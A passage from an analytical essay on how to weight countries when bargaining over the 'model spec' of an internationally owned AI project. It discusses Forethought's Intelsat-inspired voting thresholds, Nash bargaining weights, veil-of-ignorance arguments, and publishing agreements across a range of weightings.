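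These important decisions include constraints on the AI's "model spec", the document that describes how it should behave. Such constraints would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). If only founders voted, the United States would have 78 per cent of the votes and could meet the first condition alone, but it would need five partners to meet the second. Its Shapley value, the measure that Laruelle and Valenciano link to bargaining power, would then be 4/9, and each of the others would have about 0.07. Without the second condition, the United States would have a value of 1 and the others would have no power.

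The exact wording therefore matters. The draft treaty attached to the proposal mentions only the two-thirds majority of votes and leaves out the founders' agreement. Suppose companies, whose shares would have no votes, bought the whole 23 per cent for sale, and all other owners could vote. If the threshold counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 52 of 77, or 67.5 per cent, just enough to decide on the model spec by itself. Forethought expects many of the proposal's specifics to be wrong, and this omission would be easy to fix.

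Intelsat's first agreement used a different safeguard. Forethought reports that 14 types of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. For some of them, including budgets and launches, the additional share needed fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent, so if those three sided with the United States, the Europeans could only delay such a decision. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

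### Who sets the weights?

Someone has to choose the weights before the representatives can bargain. If the representatives bargain over the weights, they need another set of weights for that negotiation, which someone also has to choose.

For the strictness clause, negotiating over the weights only returns the weights the representatives started with. P and R gain s, which equals their combined weight W, and Q and S gain 1 − W. Suppose the representatives choose W by weighted Nash bargaining in which P and R have a combined weight of V. They maximise W^V × (1 − W)^(1 − V), so W = V. If they start with equal weights, they choose a W of 0.50, and if they start with population weights, they choose 0.81. Further rounds of bargaining over the weights would not change the result. Looking for a weighting rule that reproduces itself doesn't help either, because every rule does so on this clause.

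Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should approximate the agreements people would reach, and they use the symmetric Nash product as one way to define the ideal agreement. Where a full negotiation would take too many resources, they suggest that people could instead bargain over how much weight each person's welfare should have, with equal weights as a reasonable default. But when representatives bargain for countries of different sizes, people have equal weight only if each representative is weighted by population. Bargaining over weights itself requires weights, and a default of equal weights can end that regress only after someone has decided whether the parties are people or countries.

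Bachmann and colleagues would set the weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. The council would still need a rule for choosing its members. A council with one member from each country would probably prefer different weights from a council drawn at random from the whole population.

Intelsat's founders postponed the problem rather than solving it in principle. The United States got favourable terms quickly in 1964 by promising to renegotiate them later, and the renegotiation led to the 40 per cent cap. Forethought's proposal copies this idea, with a final agreement due within five years after AGI is developed or by 2045, whichever comes first. The promise would be harder to rely on here, since a country that already controlled the most powerful AI might have little reason to accept a smaller share.

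### Choosing before interests are known

People may find it easier to agree on weights before they know which weights would favour them. Suppose that, in the earlier example with many clauses, the four representatives choose weights before anyone drafts the clauses. A constituency with weight w expects an average gain of (1 + w)/2.

This removes some opportunities for manipulation. R can no longer support extra weight for P just because the two agree about strictness. But the representatives still know which constituency they represent, and each still wants more weight for it. If they bargain as equals, they maximise (1 + w₁)(1 + w₂)(1 + w₃)(1 + w₄), which gives equal weights. If they bargain with population weights, P gets all the weight. Each extra unit of weight raises any constituency's expected gain by half a unit, and P's gain counts for so much more that the others' losses never outweigh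 it.

A thicker veil of ignorance would also hide which constituency a person belongs to. The weights would then depend on how that person imagines the random draw that assigns their constituency and how much risk they accept.

| Person behind the veil | Preferred weights |
|---|---|
| Equally likely to be any of the 1,805 million people, wants the highest expected gain | All the weight to P |
| Equally likely to come from any of the four constituencies, wants the highest expected gain | Indifferent |
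| Equally likely to come from any of the four constituencies, dislikes risk | Equal |
| Wants the worst-off constituency to do as well as possible | Equal |

The disagreement between the rows is old. Moore and colleagues note that John Rawls and John Harsanyi both argued from behind a veil of ignorance, but Rawls concluded that society should help the worst off and Harsanyi that it should maximise expected value. Drawing a person at random, rather than a country, also assumes that population should take priority over equality between states, which is the question the veil was supposed to settle.

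Choosing the weights early is still useful as a procedural rule, because it stops the parties from adjusting them until they get the clause they want. It helps less if the parties can predict their positions. For example, a country with many AI developers probably knows before the first draft that it will often want a lenient specification.

### Requiring agreement under two rules

Negotiators who cannot choose between two weighting rules could require an agreement to satisfy both, as the EU Council does with countries and populations. Nash bargaining can include this requirement in several ways, some of which work better than others.

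A specification could give each party the larger of its guarantees under equal and population weights. P would then be entitled to 0.776 of its best possible gain, and Q, R and S to 0.25 of theirs. No level s satisfies all of these guarantees, because P's requires s to be at least 0.776 and those of Q and S require it to be at most 0.75. If each party instead received the smaller of its two guarantees, every level from 0.25 to 0.81 would be acceptable, so the guarantees would do little to narrow the choice.

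Another option is to accept an amendment only if it increases both weighted products. Both products rise with s when s is below 0.50 and fall when it is above 0.81. Between these levels, any change that increases one product lowers the other, so no amendment can pass. A first draft in this range would therefore stay unchanged, and the negotiators would argue about who writes it instead of about the weights.

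The negotiators could also multiply the two products together, which is equivalent to averaging the weights and gives a level of about 0.65. This method always produces an answer, but counting the two rules equally is itself a choice of weights. P would prefer to give more weight to population, and S to countries.

Two tests are more useful for deciding whether to adopt a text than for writing it. The six-of-nine requirement in Forethought's proposal, for example, would prevent the United States from imposing a model spec, but it does not determine which of the many acceptable specs the founders should choose. Adding a second test also makes more texts fail. If a specification is urgent, the parties should consider what happens until one is adopted, because the side that prefers having no specification benefits from every extra test.

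### Publishing results for a range of weights

An arbitrator can also calculate the agreement under several sets of weights and publish all the results. According to Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, one benefit of voting theory is that it makes the value judgements behind an aggregation method explicit. Publishing the results does this for weights, because the citizens of S can see how much strictness they would have to accept because of population weights, and those of P can see how much they would give up under equal ones.

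For the strictness clause alone, the results range from 0.50 to 0.81 under the population-based rules, and down to 0.20 if computing power counts. The range can be much narrower when the parties negotiate several clauses together. In the earlier example of a trade between two clauses, with strictness levels s and t, suppose P and R replace A and gain 3s + t, while Q and S replace B and gain (1 − s) + 3(1 − t).

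| Weights | First clause, s | Second clause, t |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0 |
| Square root of population | 1 | 0 |
| Population | 1 | 0.24 |
| Computing power | 0.80 | 0 |

For any combined weight of P and R between 1/4 and 3/4, the parties agree on s = 1 and t = 0. If they moved away from this agreement, one side would lose three units for every unit the other gained, which only very unequal weights can justify. Equal and square-root weights therefore lead to the same specification, and population weights change only the second clause.

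Fixed drafts can have a similar effect. If the representatives had to choose between strictness levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, they would adopt 0.5 under equal and square-root weights, 0.9 under population weights and 0.1 under computing-power weights. A published range would show that the outcome depends on the choice between square-root and population weights, but not on the choice between equal and square-root weights.

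The range should also cover the disagreement point and the shape of the gains, since both can change the strictness level as much as the weights do. An arbitrator who varied only the weights would make the results look more certain than they are. Reporting several agreements at once has some precedent in theory. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025), for instance, defines a bargaining solution as a rule that may select a set of agreements rather than just one.

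A range does not determine which specification to adopt, and each side may quote the figure it likes best. But it can reduce the number of clauses for which the parties need to agree on weights. They could sign the clauses that stay the same under every serious proposal, provided they keep together any clauses that were traded against each other. If they separated s from t in the example above, each side would lose the concession that made the agreement acceptable.
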